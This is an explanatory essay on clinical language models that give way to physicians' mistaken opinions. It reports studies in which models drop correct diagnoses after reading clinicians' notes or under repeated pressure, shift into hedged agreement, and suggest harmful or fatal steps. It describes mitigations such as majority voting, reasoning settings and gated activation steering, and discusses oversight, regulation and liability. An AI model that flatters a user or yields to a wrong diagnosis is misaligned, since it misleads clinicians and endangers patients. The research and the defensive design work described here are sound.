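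Lopez and colleagues applied the rule to the harmful steps in the misleading notes. Across all 21 configurations, an average of 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in at least one of 20 answers, but only 5.3% remained under the rule, and in ten configurations none did.

This comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because a physician normally asks only once. The published figures set limits on the risk from a single answer. A step that appeared in one to ten of the runs had a 5% to 50% chance of appearing in any one run, and a step that passed the filter had at least a 55% chance. The middle column uses these limits.

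| Potential harm | In at least one of 20 answers | In a single answer | After the majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 14% to 40% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 14% to 39% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 7% to 25% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 4% to 19% | 5.3% |

The rule might cut the risk of seeing a fatal suggestion by anywhere from zero to nearly three-quarters, though the reduction probably falls between those extremes. The researchers could calculate it from their records of the individual runs.

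The rule also removed 20.5% of the experts' helpful steps. It kept 73.1%, and the remaining 6.4% never appeared in the models' output.

Adding doubt to the note and then applying the majority rule looks more promising than either measure alone. With both in place, 2.8% of the mild harmful steps would remain, along with 1.2% of the moderate, 0.5% of the severe and 2.9% of the fatal ones (last column of the earlier table). However, the majority rule alone removes 20.5% of helpful steps, and the combination might remove more.

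Twenty runs cost about 20 times as much as one, and the software has to count "CT angiogram" and "scan the chest for a clot" as the same step. Fewer runs would be cheaper but less reliable. If a model suggests a harmful step 30% of the time, the step has a 2% chance of appearing in a majority of 20 runs and a 16% chance of appearing in a majority of five.

The researchers tested the rule only on next steps. It would be a poor way to edit a list of diagnoses, because it could remove a rare and dangerous disease that appears in seven of 20 answers and that the physician may have overlooked. Software could instead show her every diagnosis with the number of answers that included it.

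### Letting the model reason for longer

A hospital can often choose how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning made GPT-5 harder to mislead. The misleading notes lowered its performance by 10.4 percentage points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at the low, medium and high reasoning settings. Qwen3's performance fell by 11.7 points in the standard version and by 3.9 points in the reasoning version.

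Claude's results were less consistent. The detailed figures in the supplement imply that Opus 4.5 lost 3.1 points without extended thinking, 5.2 with the smallest thinking budget and 1.1 with a budget of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a small amount of reasoning may be worse than none. Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, with no clear trend. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing at either of its settings.

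A reasoning setting that protects a model from a misleading note can make it respond worse when a physician disputes its answer. GPT-5 with reasoning rejected about three-quarters of valid corrections, while Opus with a large thinking budget gave in more often to reasoned arguments for a wrong diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of reasoning separately for each model and task, and using more when a physician shares her own diagnoses and plan. For GPT-5, this could mean high reasoning while it reads her note and none while she disputes its answer, but this combination would need separate testing.

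### Recording the model's answer first

Software can also keep the physician's opinion from the model until it has saved the model's answer. The physician enters only the findings at first and adds her opinion afterwards. Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that readily adopt clinicians' ideas.

If the model's answer is saved before it receives the physician's note, that answer can't contain anything copied from the note. Instructing the model to analyse the case first doesn't guarantee this. In the real case where clinicians' notes cut GPT-4o's success rate from 90.0% to 2.2%, saving the answer first would have kept the correct diagnosis on the screen nine times out of ten.

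If the physician reads that answer before forming her own view, she may anchor on it. The trial of who should go first could not rule out this risk. She can avoid it by writing down her own list before opening the model's, but this takes extra time, so a physician on a busy shift may skip it.

A physician's opinion can still influence the model through the way she presents the case. *CLIMB* (2026) tests whether models can diagnose two conditions in the same patient during a conversation. When both conditions were equally severe, GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to find the one whose findings opened the consultation as the other, although its prompt included an instruction not to stop at one diagnosis. A physician who suspects pneumonia may begin with the findings that suggest it. A form with a fixed order for entering findings would make this less likely, though she could still leave some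 out.

Eventually somebody has to combine the two lists. If the model does, it has to process the physician's list and may then drop a diagnosis that appeared only on its own. Lopez and colleagues warn that this can happen even when a hospital carefully separates the original answers. Their evidence is indirect, because the models in their experiment had the clinician's note before writing either list. But the concern is reasonable, and the software can easily guard against it by leaving the model's saved list unchanged and letting the model comment on the physician's list.

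A saved answer can also become outdated. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) examines models that receive their own previous assessment of a patient along with new information, and treats harmful dependence on that assessment as a problem to reduce. When new findings arrive, running the model again in a fresh session is therefore safer than asking it to revise its first answer.

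### Changing the model's internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's calculations directly, whereas the measures so far change what the model reads or how often it runs. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which determine the next word. Software can add chosen numbers to these activations while the model writes, without changing its parameters. This requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital could do it with a model it runs itself but not with one it reaches through a developer's website.

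In the simplest method, researchers average a model's activations when it agrees with users and when it disagrees, then subtract the first average from the second. Adding the difference to the model's activations makes it more likely to disagree. Buchan (2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. The method reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both a statement and its opposite, such as whether cats or dogs are better. But it also reduced agreement with plainly correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The same side effect would make a clinical model dispute correct diagnoses.

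The method can also change the form a model's sycophancy takes. In *Beacon* (2025), steering a small Qwen model raised its accuracy on a sycophancy test from about 67% to 76%. The published percentages imply that its failures fell from 15 to 11 out of 45, but that cases of hedged agreement among them rose from four to seven. A physician might find hedged agreement harder to recognise than flattery.

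Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, tried to limit the side effects by steering only when a conversation seems to call for it. Their method has five steps:

1. They wrote pairs of answers to the same question about a patient's record. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet and the user asks about naproxen. One answer stays with the record and the other wrongly confirms an allergy to naproxen.
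2. They ran the pairs through the model and recorded the output of its attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of the text. They looked for heads whose output differed between faithful and unfaithful answers, then kept those that affected the behaviour when switched off.
3. For each of these heads, they calculated the direction from its average output for unfaithful answers to its average for faithful ones.
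4. They trained two detectors to read the user's latest message. One estimates whether it contains a false claim and the other whether it applies pressure, each on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. They tried different strengths and chose the smallest that changed the behaviour while keeping the text accurate and fluent.

While the model writes, the software adjusts each selected head as follows:

new output = old output + α × *s* × ρ × σ × *v*

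Here *v* is the direction from step 3, α is the strength from step 5, *s* is the detector's reading, and σ is how much the head's output normally varies. The factor ρ shrinks after the first few words so that steering mainly affects how the answer begins. Suppose α is 6, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 1. If the physician insists on something false and the detector reads 0.8, the software moves the output by 6 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 2.4 in the chosen direction. If she asks an ordinary question and the detector reads 0.02, the software moves it by only 0.06.

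The researchers tested two small Google models, MedGemma 1.5 (4 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion), on 200 reconstructed hospital records. A typical question was which hospital service was treating a patient. The user then insisted on a wrong answer in four increasingly forceful messages, the last of which attributed that answer to a named doctor.

| | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
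| Series of messages | 600 | 600 |
| Steered model held out longer | 551 | 487 |
| Steered model gave in sooner | 12 | 48 |
| Increase in computing time | 85% | 3% |

Ordinary answers barely changed. The false-claim detector activated on about 4% of normal questions and the pressure detector on about 2%. In a smaller comparison of 20 model configurations on ten records, the two steered models did about as well as models with more than 100 billion parameters.

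A method this effective might also have made the models refuse valid corrections. To check, Tripathi and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the conversation 100 times and had the user ask the model to look at the record again. Gemma never rejected the information in the record, and MedGemma did so twice. However, the false-claim detector's average reading for MedGemma was 0.99 in this test, even though the user was right. The detectors seem to respond more to the presence of an objection than to whether it is sound.

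The test was also much easier than correcting a diagnosis, because the right answer was written in the record. When a physician tells the model about crackling they just heard in a patient's lung, that evidence isn't in the record yet. The steering was trained to reject claims that the record doesn't support, so a steered model might dismiss an observation that should change its answer, a risk the study didn't test.

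The method also may not work widely. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give in. They seemed to find one in a pilot, where it scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.53 on questions they hadn't used to find it. With more data, the best scores for the two models were 0.58 and 0.55. Their models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they examined a different part of the calculation from Tripathi and colleagues, whose detectors scored between 0.74 and 0.94 on new messages. The result shows why a hospital should ask whether a developer tested such a method on fresh cases, though it doesn't contradict the gated method.

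The best current models may hardly need gated steering for this kind of question. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 5 withstood every message in the ten-record comparison, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood nearly all. Gated steering would mainly help a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers, for example to keep patients' records on site.

### Showing the default beside the steered answer

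A physician who sees only the final answer can't tell how much her opinion affected it. Software could show the default answer beside the steered one, with a label explaining each difference. The label "Pneumonia moved from second to first after you named it" would show that the change reflects her opinion, while "Blood clot moved from second to first after you entered a swollen calf" would show that it reflects evidence.

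The model shouldn't write these labels itself. Lopez and colleagues asked models to label the source of each item, but such a label is wrong whenever a model has copied a diagnosis into the list it presents as its own. Rerunning the model with one thing added at a time is a more reliable way to find what caused a change. If pneumonia moves to the top when the software adds only the physician's opinion, her opinion caused the change.

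With this method, the software would have to run each version several times, because answers vary between identical runs, as Basu's experiment with patients' values showed. Two additions can also interact. A swollen calf and a recent flight might each change the answer little alone but a lot together, and the software would then attribute the combined effect to whichever it added second.

Nobody appears to have tested such a display with physicians, but studies of other interfaces offer some guidance. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that senior clinicians spent extra time checking and criticising an AI system's advice, while junior clinicians used the system to structure their own analysis. The juniors' self-rated workload fell from 51.5 to 45.7 on a 100-point scale. Senior physicians might therefore use a second column to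 question the first, as intended, while juniors might need more prompting to do so.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) compared several kinds of information an AI can show clinicians making treatment decisions, including unusual features of the case, risk scores, common treatments for similar patients and a direct recommendation. These all describe the patient or the treatment, but none shows a physician how her own input changed the advice.

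Extra information also takes up physicians' attention. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool Penda Health built for its clinics. The tool marks its feedback green, yellow or red by severity. The developers had to adjust the thresholds to avoid alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they start ignoring them. A display that flagged every reordered diagnosis would have the same problem, so it should probably highlight only changes that could affect what happens to the patient.

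A trial could test whether the display helps. Researchers could give half the physicians only the steered answer and the other half both columns, using cases where a misleading note causes the model to drop the correct diagnosis. They would count how many physicians in each group noticed that the diagnosis was missing.

### One patient, four sets of answers

The breathless woman's case shows how a hospital could combine these measures. All the numbers are invented.

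Her physician examines her and writes down pneumonia, pleurisy and a cracked rib as possible diagnoses. The physician then enters the findings in a form, without her own opinion. The software runs the model 20 times and saves the results as the default. A clot appears in 18 of the 20 lists, and the most common plan is a CT scan and a night in hospital.

The physician opens the default and disagrees. She types that she thinks this is pneumonia and wants to start antibiotics and send the woman home. The software adds a statement of doubt to the physician's note, runs the model another 20 times in new sessions, and shows the physician these results beside the default.

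| What the model receives | Clot on the list | Pneumonia listed first | Usual plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings only | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | CT scan and a night in hospital |
| Findings and the physician's opinion | 13 of 20 | 11 of 20 | CT scan and antibiotics |
| Findings and a swollen calf | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | CT scan and a night in hospital |
| Findings, a swollen calf and the wish to go home | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | CT scan this evening, then home on a blood thinner if a clot is small and low-risk |

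The second row shows a warning: "Blood clot dropped from 18 lists to 13. No new finding explains this." The statement of doubt has limited the influence of her note but not removed it. Because the default is still on screen, the physician can see that the model now agrees with her partly because of what she told it.

The majority rule removes her proposal to send the woman home, which appears in only six of the 20 answers. A suggestion to examine the calves appears in only eight, but it stays visible because the hospital applies the rule to treatments and discharges, not to simple examinations. The physician reads the suggestion, returns to the bedside and finds that the left calf is swollen.

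She enters the finding, and the software reruns the model without her opinion, which she formed before she knew about the calf. Every list now includes a clot. This time the label gives the swollen calf as the cause of the change, so she has a medical reason to accept it.

The physician then asks the woman what matters to her and learns that she badly wants to sleep at home. The software adds this and runs the model a fourth time. The plan changes but the diagnoses don't. This is correct, because the only new information is what the patient wants. If the clot had disappeared from several lists, the display would have shown that the model was treating her wish as evidence about her lungs.

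The case took 80 runs of the model, and the physician had to write her own list, read a comparison and return to the bedside. A hospital would probably reserve this process for decisions where a mistake could cause serious harm. Researchers have tested the statement of doubt and the majority rule on difficult published cases, but not with physicians at work, and they have not tested the whole sequence.

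The sequence also depends on a good default. If the model had left the clot off its first 20 lists, its later answers would have matched the default, and the display would not have warned the physician.

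## Who should control the settings, and who answers for the result?

A saved default protects a patient only while it stays the same. In the example of the breathless woman, the physician's suspicion of pneumonia affected only the tool's answers about her. But a tool could also learn from what a physician accepts and rejects, and apply what it learned to every patient she treats afterwards.

Suppose a tool recommends a CT scan whenever the chance of a clot is above 2%. The physician thinks this produces too many scans and would order one only above 10%. Each time she rejects a scan, the tool moves its threshold a tenth of the remaining distance towards hers. After *n* rejections, the threshold in per cent is

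threshold = 10 − 8 × 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>

The threshold for recommending a scan reaches 5.3% after five rejections and 7.2% after ten. On the first day, the model would have recommended a scan for a patient with a 5% chance of a clot, but after the fifth rejection it would not. The physician never opened a settings menu and may not know that the threshold has changed.

Under the threshold formula, a 2% cutoff means that finding a clot matters 49 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary scan, and a 10% cutoff means it matters nine times as much. That ratio should come from the patient, but the tool has learned it from the physician and will apply it to a woman who dreads a clot.

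A learned preference also defeats the safeguard of running the model on the findings alone, because that run already includes the preference. The default and steered answers would agree, so the display would show no warning. To expose the change, the software would have to rerun the case with the physician's profile switched off.

If the tool has learned the wrong lesson, it may never receive the data that would correct it. Once it stops recommending scans for patients with a 5% risk of a clot, the physician has no recommendation to accept, and a patient whose clot she missed may go to another hospital. Sometimes the lesson will be right, for example if her clinic sees mostly young people, who rarely have clots. But she could enter that fact about her patients openly as evidence.

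### The case against customised clinical AI

Kristin Kostick-Quenet argued against customised clinical AI in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. She distinguishes discovering information from adapting how a tool delivers it, and she wants hospitals to limit and audit customisation.

Her distinction is easiest to see in radiology. Suppose a tool marks 100 small spots on lung scans in a month, of which 98 are harmless and two are early cancers. The radiologist dismisses nearly all of them and is nearly always right. A tool that learned from these dismissals would stop marking small spots, including both cancers, which would be a change in discovery. If the tool kept marking all 100 but listed them after the large spots because the radiologist likes to read in that order, it would change only the delivery.

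The boundary is less firm than this suggests. A radiologist in a hurry may not reach the end of the list, so moving an item down can have the same effect as deleting it. Wording can also have this effect, if a tool learns to write "probably benign" for a physician who dislikes alarming language. A hospital could check a delivery setting by giving physicians the same cases in both formats and comparing their decisions.

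An audit of learned preferences could work in a similar way. The hospital would keep a fixed set of test cases, say 200 patients with a confirmed clot, and run them through the tool with each physician's profile and with none. Suppose the tool lists a clot for 180 patients without a profile, 178 with physician A's profile and 150 with physician B's. Physician B's profile has then led the tool to miss 30 more clots than it would with no profile. The hospital could reset that profile without having to decide whether the physician's habits were reasonable. It would need to repeat the test because the profiles keep changing.

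### What clinicians want to adjust

The obvious reply to Kostick-Quenet is that physicians ignore tools that don't suit the way they work. Clinicians do ask for customisation in software that drafts consultation notes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that they asked for better default behaviour, versions for different specialties and types of visit, and personal controls.

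One wanted the software to "record what the clinician says" instead of producing its own version. That is sensible for a note, which is supposed to contain the clinician's assessment, but it would be bad for a diagnostic model, because the model would repeat the clinician's opinion as if it were independent analysis. A setting that is safe in a hospital's note-taking software could therefore be harmful in its diagnostic software, even if the same company sells both.

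Several clinicians also wanted more cautious wording by default, and one wanted how certain the tool sounds to depend on the strength of the evidence. The second request is safer, because if a tool hedges everything equally, "possible pneumonia" could mean a chance of 5% or 60%.

Researchers have suggested customisation for diagnosis and treatment as well. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of qualitative studies, found that clinicians often doubt such systems because the systems lack bedside observations. It suggests that an interactive, customisable design could help protect clinicians' autonomy. *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* favours adapting the AI to the clinician's professional background.

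These wishes and proposals don't show that customisation makes physicians use a tool more. Low use is a problem, since only about 70% of participants in the Pakistani trial with planted errors consulted GPT-4o at all, but nobody asked whether a different layout would have persuaded the rest. The clinicians' requests about notes also mostly concern format, fidelity and wording, which a hospital could grant without letting the tool learn which diagnoses a physician prefers to see.

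### Five possible holders of control

The physician, developer, hospital, patient and insurer all have some claim to control a model's settings. The table gives one reasonable way to divide the settings among them.

| Holder | What it knows | What it gains | Settings it could reasonably hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves across many hospitals and versions | Sales, which may reward a model that pleases its users | Limits that apply everywhere, such as keeping a dangerous diagnosis on the list when a physician merely doubts it |
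| Hospital | Its equipment, its staff and the diseases common among its patients | Fees or savings, depending on how it earns its money | The choice of model, the amount of reasoning, and instructions about local conditions |
| Physician | What she found when she examined the patient | Time, and reassurance when the model agrees with her | Findings and arguments for one patient, and layout for all of them |
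| Patient | Which outcomes she wants and which she fears | Her own health | The weight of benefit against harm in her own treatment |
| Insurer | Costs and patterns of care across many patients | Savings when it refuses to pay | Coverage rules, shown separately from the medical advice |

The developer's limits would protect patients from a careless hospital or a mistaken physician, but they are value judgements too. A rule that keeps a clot on the list of possible diagnoses whenever its probability exceeds 1% will cause some unnecessary scans. Developers should therefore publish their limits so that hospitals can object to them.

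Hospitals already have strong control over the model through the system prompt. A hospital might tell the model to suggest a blood test before any scan to spare patients radiation, because the scanner is overbooked, or because scans lose the hospital money. The physician can't judge which reason applies if she doesn't know the instruction exists. A hospital can reasonably write such instructions as long as she can read them and set them aside for a particular patient.

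General-purpose models may make this difficult. OpenAI ranks instructions from whoever builds a product on the model above those from the user, so a hospital's general rule about scans would normally override a physician's request on behalf of one patient. The patient has the most to lose, but the ranking doesn't include her wishes unless someone types them in.

The patient's control also has limits, since her preferences shouldn't change the model's probabilities or her priority relative to other patients. If she would rather leave the decision to her physician, the software shouldn't first make her fill in a form rating how much she values each possible outcome.

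The insurer has the weakest claim to adjust medical advice, as the refusal letter for the 14-year-old boy suggests. Its best argument is that money spent on a treatment of little value can't be spent on other patients, whom the physician doesn't see. That justifies public rules about what the insurer will pay for, but not changing the medical recommendation to match them. A physician who is told "a scan is advisable, but this plan does not cover it" can appeal, while one who is told only "no scan needed" has no reason to.

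Some simple programs already keep an insurer's or hospital's restrictions separate from clinical judgements. They show a physician which drugs are on the formulary, the list that the insurer or hospital has approved, and suggest alternatives when the list changes. The physician doesn't mistake a restriction for a judgement about which drug works best.

### The American test of independent review

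In the United States, the rules for a clinical AI tool depend heavily on whether it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's current guidance on the exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, provides a transcript of the full text, dated 29 January, in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

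A program must meet four conditions to be exempt. It can't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heartbeat trace. It must use medical information about the patient or sources such as guidelines and published studies. Its recommendations must go to a health professional and support her judgement without replacing it. She must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

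To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the program is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. These recommendations are not binding, and a developer may use another approach that gives the professional the same ability.

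The guidance allows for adjustment. It exempts order sets, which are prepared groups of tests and treatments, even when developers tailor them to a clinician's preference. Another example is software that flags test results outside a range set by the laboratory or the clinician. A third is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, taking account of the patient's preferences, for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If only one option is clinically appropriate, as may happen with such a plan, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that meets the other criteria.

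Hidden adjustments fit the guidance less well. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose which information it considers or which variables most influenced its advice. The FDA would regulate this program as a device because a professional can't review the basis for its recommendations. By the same reasoning, a tool that didn't disclose either a hospital's instruction to avoid scans or a profile learned from the physician would have trouble passing the test.

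None of the guidance's examples covers a model that adopts the physician's own opinion, a case where independent review may offer little protection. If the physician types that early pneumonia can leave an X-ray clear, and the model cites this as a reason for ranking pneumonia first, she will find the reason sound because it is hers. To judge the model's contribution, she would have to know which reasons it gave before it read her note, and the guidance doesn't call for this information.

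The condition also concerns what the software allows physicians to do, which may differ from what they actually do. The dermatology physicians who used CORA could all read its citations, yet some still abandoned correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

Under the test, programs that give recommendations to patients or caregivers count as devices, so an app that let a patient set her own threshold and then advised her directly would not be exempt. A program that advised her physician could use the same threshold and still be exempt. The FDA also says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the test, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is therefore a device. A program for deciding whether a breathless patient needs an urgent scan might be one too, even if it displayed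 its reasoning openly.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply a high-risk AI system ("providers") and the organisations that use it ("deployers"). For a clinical tool, these will usually be the developer and the hospital.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system.

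This list lets a physician reject a model's answer, but it doesn't give her a right to adjust the model. A developer could satisfy the override requirement with a system that accepts no instructions, as long as the physician could ignore its recommendation. The article also doesn't mention the opposite danger, that the person overseeing the model steers it towards her own mistake.

Other parts of the article could cover that danger indirectly. Oversight must reduce risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use, and experiments have made it quite foreseeable that physicians will enter mistaken opinions. A developer that knows its model abandons correct diagnoses under pressure arguably has to tell hospitals, because the person overseeing the model needs to understand this limitation. Regulators and courts haven't settled whether these readings are correct.

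*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act's clause on automation bias. It argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and it questions how a duty to make people aware of the bias could be enforced. In the Pakistani trial, training did not fully protect the physicians, which supports this doubt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for hospitals. They must follow the developer's instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create what the Act defines as a risk, they must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. A hospital that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant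 and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It is unclear whether this duty covers a hunch that a physician types into the system.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law. Mondaq, a legal news site, confirms that the second group includes medical devices.

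Three details of the amended law matter for adjustable tools:

- Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It will matter a great deal whether a new model version or a rewritten system prompt counts as a significant change, because either can alter a tool's recommendations.
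- By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that developers can be excused from some of the Act's requirements. Human oversight under Article 14 is among the requirements it may limit. The hospital's duties under Article 26 are not.
- When someone turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer stops being its legal provider. It must give the new provider technical documentation and describe known failures, unless it clearly specified that nobody should change the system in that way.

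The last rule could apply to a hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool by writing a system prompt for a general-purpose model. In law, the hospital could become the provider of a medical AI system, with the developer's duties as well as its own, even if it thinks of writing the prompt as adjusting a setting.

### Following, overriding and steering in court

If a patient is harmed, a court may ask whether her physician should have followed the model. In American law, malpractice liability depends mainly on whether the physician gave the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a legal analysis that concludes the safest use of AI is as "a confirmatory tool", because standard care protects physicians from liability. The analysis treats this as a drawback, since a model that only confirms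 what physicians already do can't improve care. For example, a physician has a legal reason to ignore a model that correctly recommends a higher dose than usual.

Jurors may be more favourable to AI than this analysis implies. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an experiment by Alexander Stremitzer, a law professor at ETH Zürich, and his colleagues. The 2,000 participants, a representative sample of American adults, each read one of four scenarios in which an algorithm suggested a drug dose and the physician followed or rejected it. According to HealthExec, giving standard care and following the AI's recommendation each reduced blame. The table shows which of these applied in each scenario.

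| AI recommended | Physician | Protected by standard care | Protected by following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | Followed it | Yes | Yes |
| The standard dose | Rejected it | No | No |
| A nonstandard dose | Followed it | No | Yes |
| A nonstandard dose | Rejected it | Yes | No |

A physician who rejects unusual advice and gives the normal dose has only one of the two protections, even though she has done what the law traditionally requires.

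*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarises an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which potential jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI had found it, but less likely if they saw data on how accurate the AI was. This makes sense, because dismissing a warning looks reckless to people who don't know how many of the AI's warnings are false. If only five in every 100 were real, a careful radiologist would dismiss most of them.

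How a physician works with the AI also seems to affect liability. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a mock-jury study in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged in a patient with a suspected stroke. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury. Participants sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice with AI assistance than when the radiologist had read it once. The injury was the same in both versions, so jurors appear to give some credit for a careful process. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that the study didn't explore the reason for the difference.

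These were reactions to short hypothetical cases, whereas in a real trial experts would testify about the standard of care. The AI in each study gave a fixed output for the physician to follow or reject. No mock-jury study appears to have tested how jurors judge a physician who changed the AI's answer before following it.

Existing results suggest an uncomfortable incentive for the physician to get the AI to agree with her. Penn State reports that in an earlier study by the same team, mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI. A radiologist can't make an image reader agree, but a physician who suspects pneumonia can argue with a language model until it does, then save the final answer. If the patient later dies of a clot, the record will show that the physician and the AI reached the same conclusion. The advice to use AI as a confirmatory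 tool makes this more tempting, and the models that are easiest to sway would give physicians the most legal protection.

A saved default would remove the physician's protection from blame, because it would show that the model had listed a clot first and dropped it only after she objected. She would then be in much the same position as the radiologist who dismissed the AI's warning. This is fair if she had no good reason to object. But it also gives physicians a reason to resist the display that would best protect their patients, or to accept every warning and order scans that patients don't need.

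A hospital can also steer the model through a system prompt that the physician cannot see. Suppose this prompt led the model to recommend a blood test, the physician followed the recommendation, and the delay harmed the patient. The physician made the final decision, but she had no chance to question the instruction behind the recommendation. If courts look only at whether she followed the AI, they will overlook the hospital's role in the harm.

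### Records of prompts and changes

Courts could assign responsibility more accurately if they knew who had changed the model's answer and how. Neither the FDA's guidance nor Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act explicitly require a hospital to keep physicians' prompts or a history of changes to the settings. Other rules may still apply, for instance if a hospital treats the exchange with the model as part of the patient's medical record.

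Article 26 comes closest, because it will require hospitals to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent that they control those logs, for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The article doesn't say that the logs must contain prompts. If the system records only the time of each use, the hospital can keep every log and still be unable to show why pneumonia moved to the top of the list. Six months is also short, because a patient may sue long after treatment.

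A physician may want a record for her own defence even if the law doesn't require one. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk*, a trade article, suggests that a malpractice case may depend on whether she considered the AI's input, why she overrode it, and whether she documented her reasoning. A one-line note would cover some of this. For the breathless woman, it might read, "Model suggested CT scan for clot. Blood test negative, patient prefers to go home, scan not ordered."

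Such a note doesn't show whether the physician influenced the model first. For that, the software would have to save:

- the findings as she entered them, and the model's answer before it received her opinion;
- each later addition, with the time, the person who made it and the answer that followed;
- the model version, the reasoning setting, the system prompt and any learned profile in use.

The hospital should save the model's answers as well as the prompts, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run, and the developer may have withdrawn the version the physician used by the time of a trial. The hospital should also keep data on how often the model's warnings prove correct, since jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they saw such figures.

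Detailed records contain private information about patients, and they may make physicians less candid with the model. A physician might hesitate to add a helpful statement of doubt to her note, for example, if a lawyer could read it in court. If the software added the statement to every note automatically, it would be evidence of hospital policy rather than of her own doubts.
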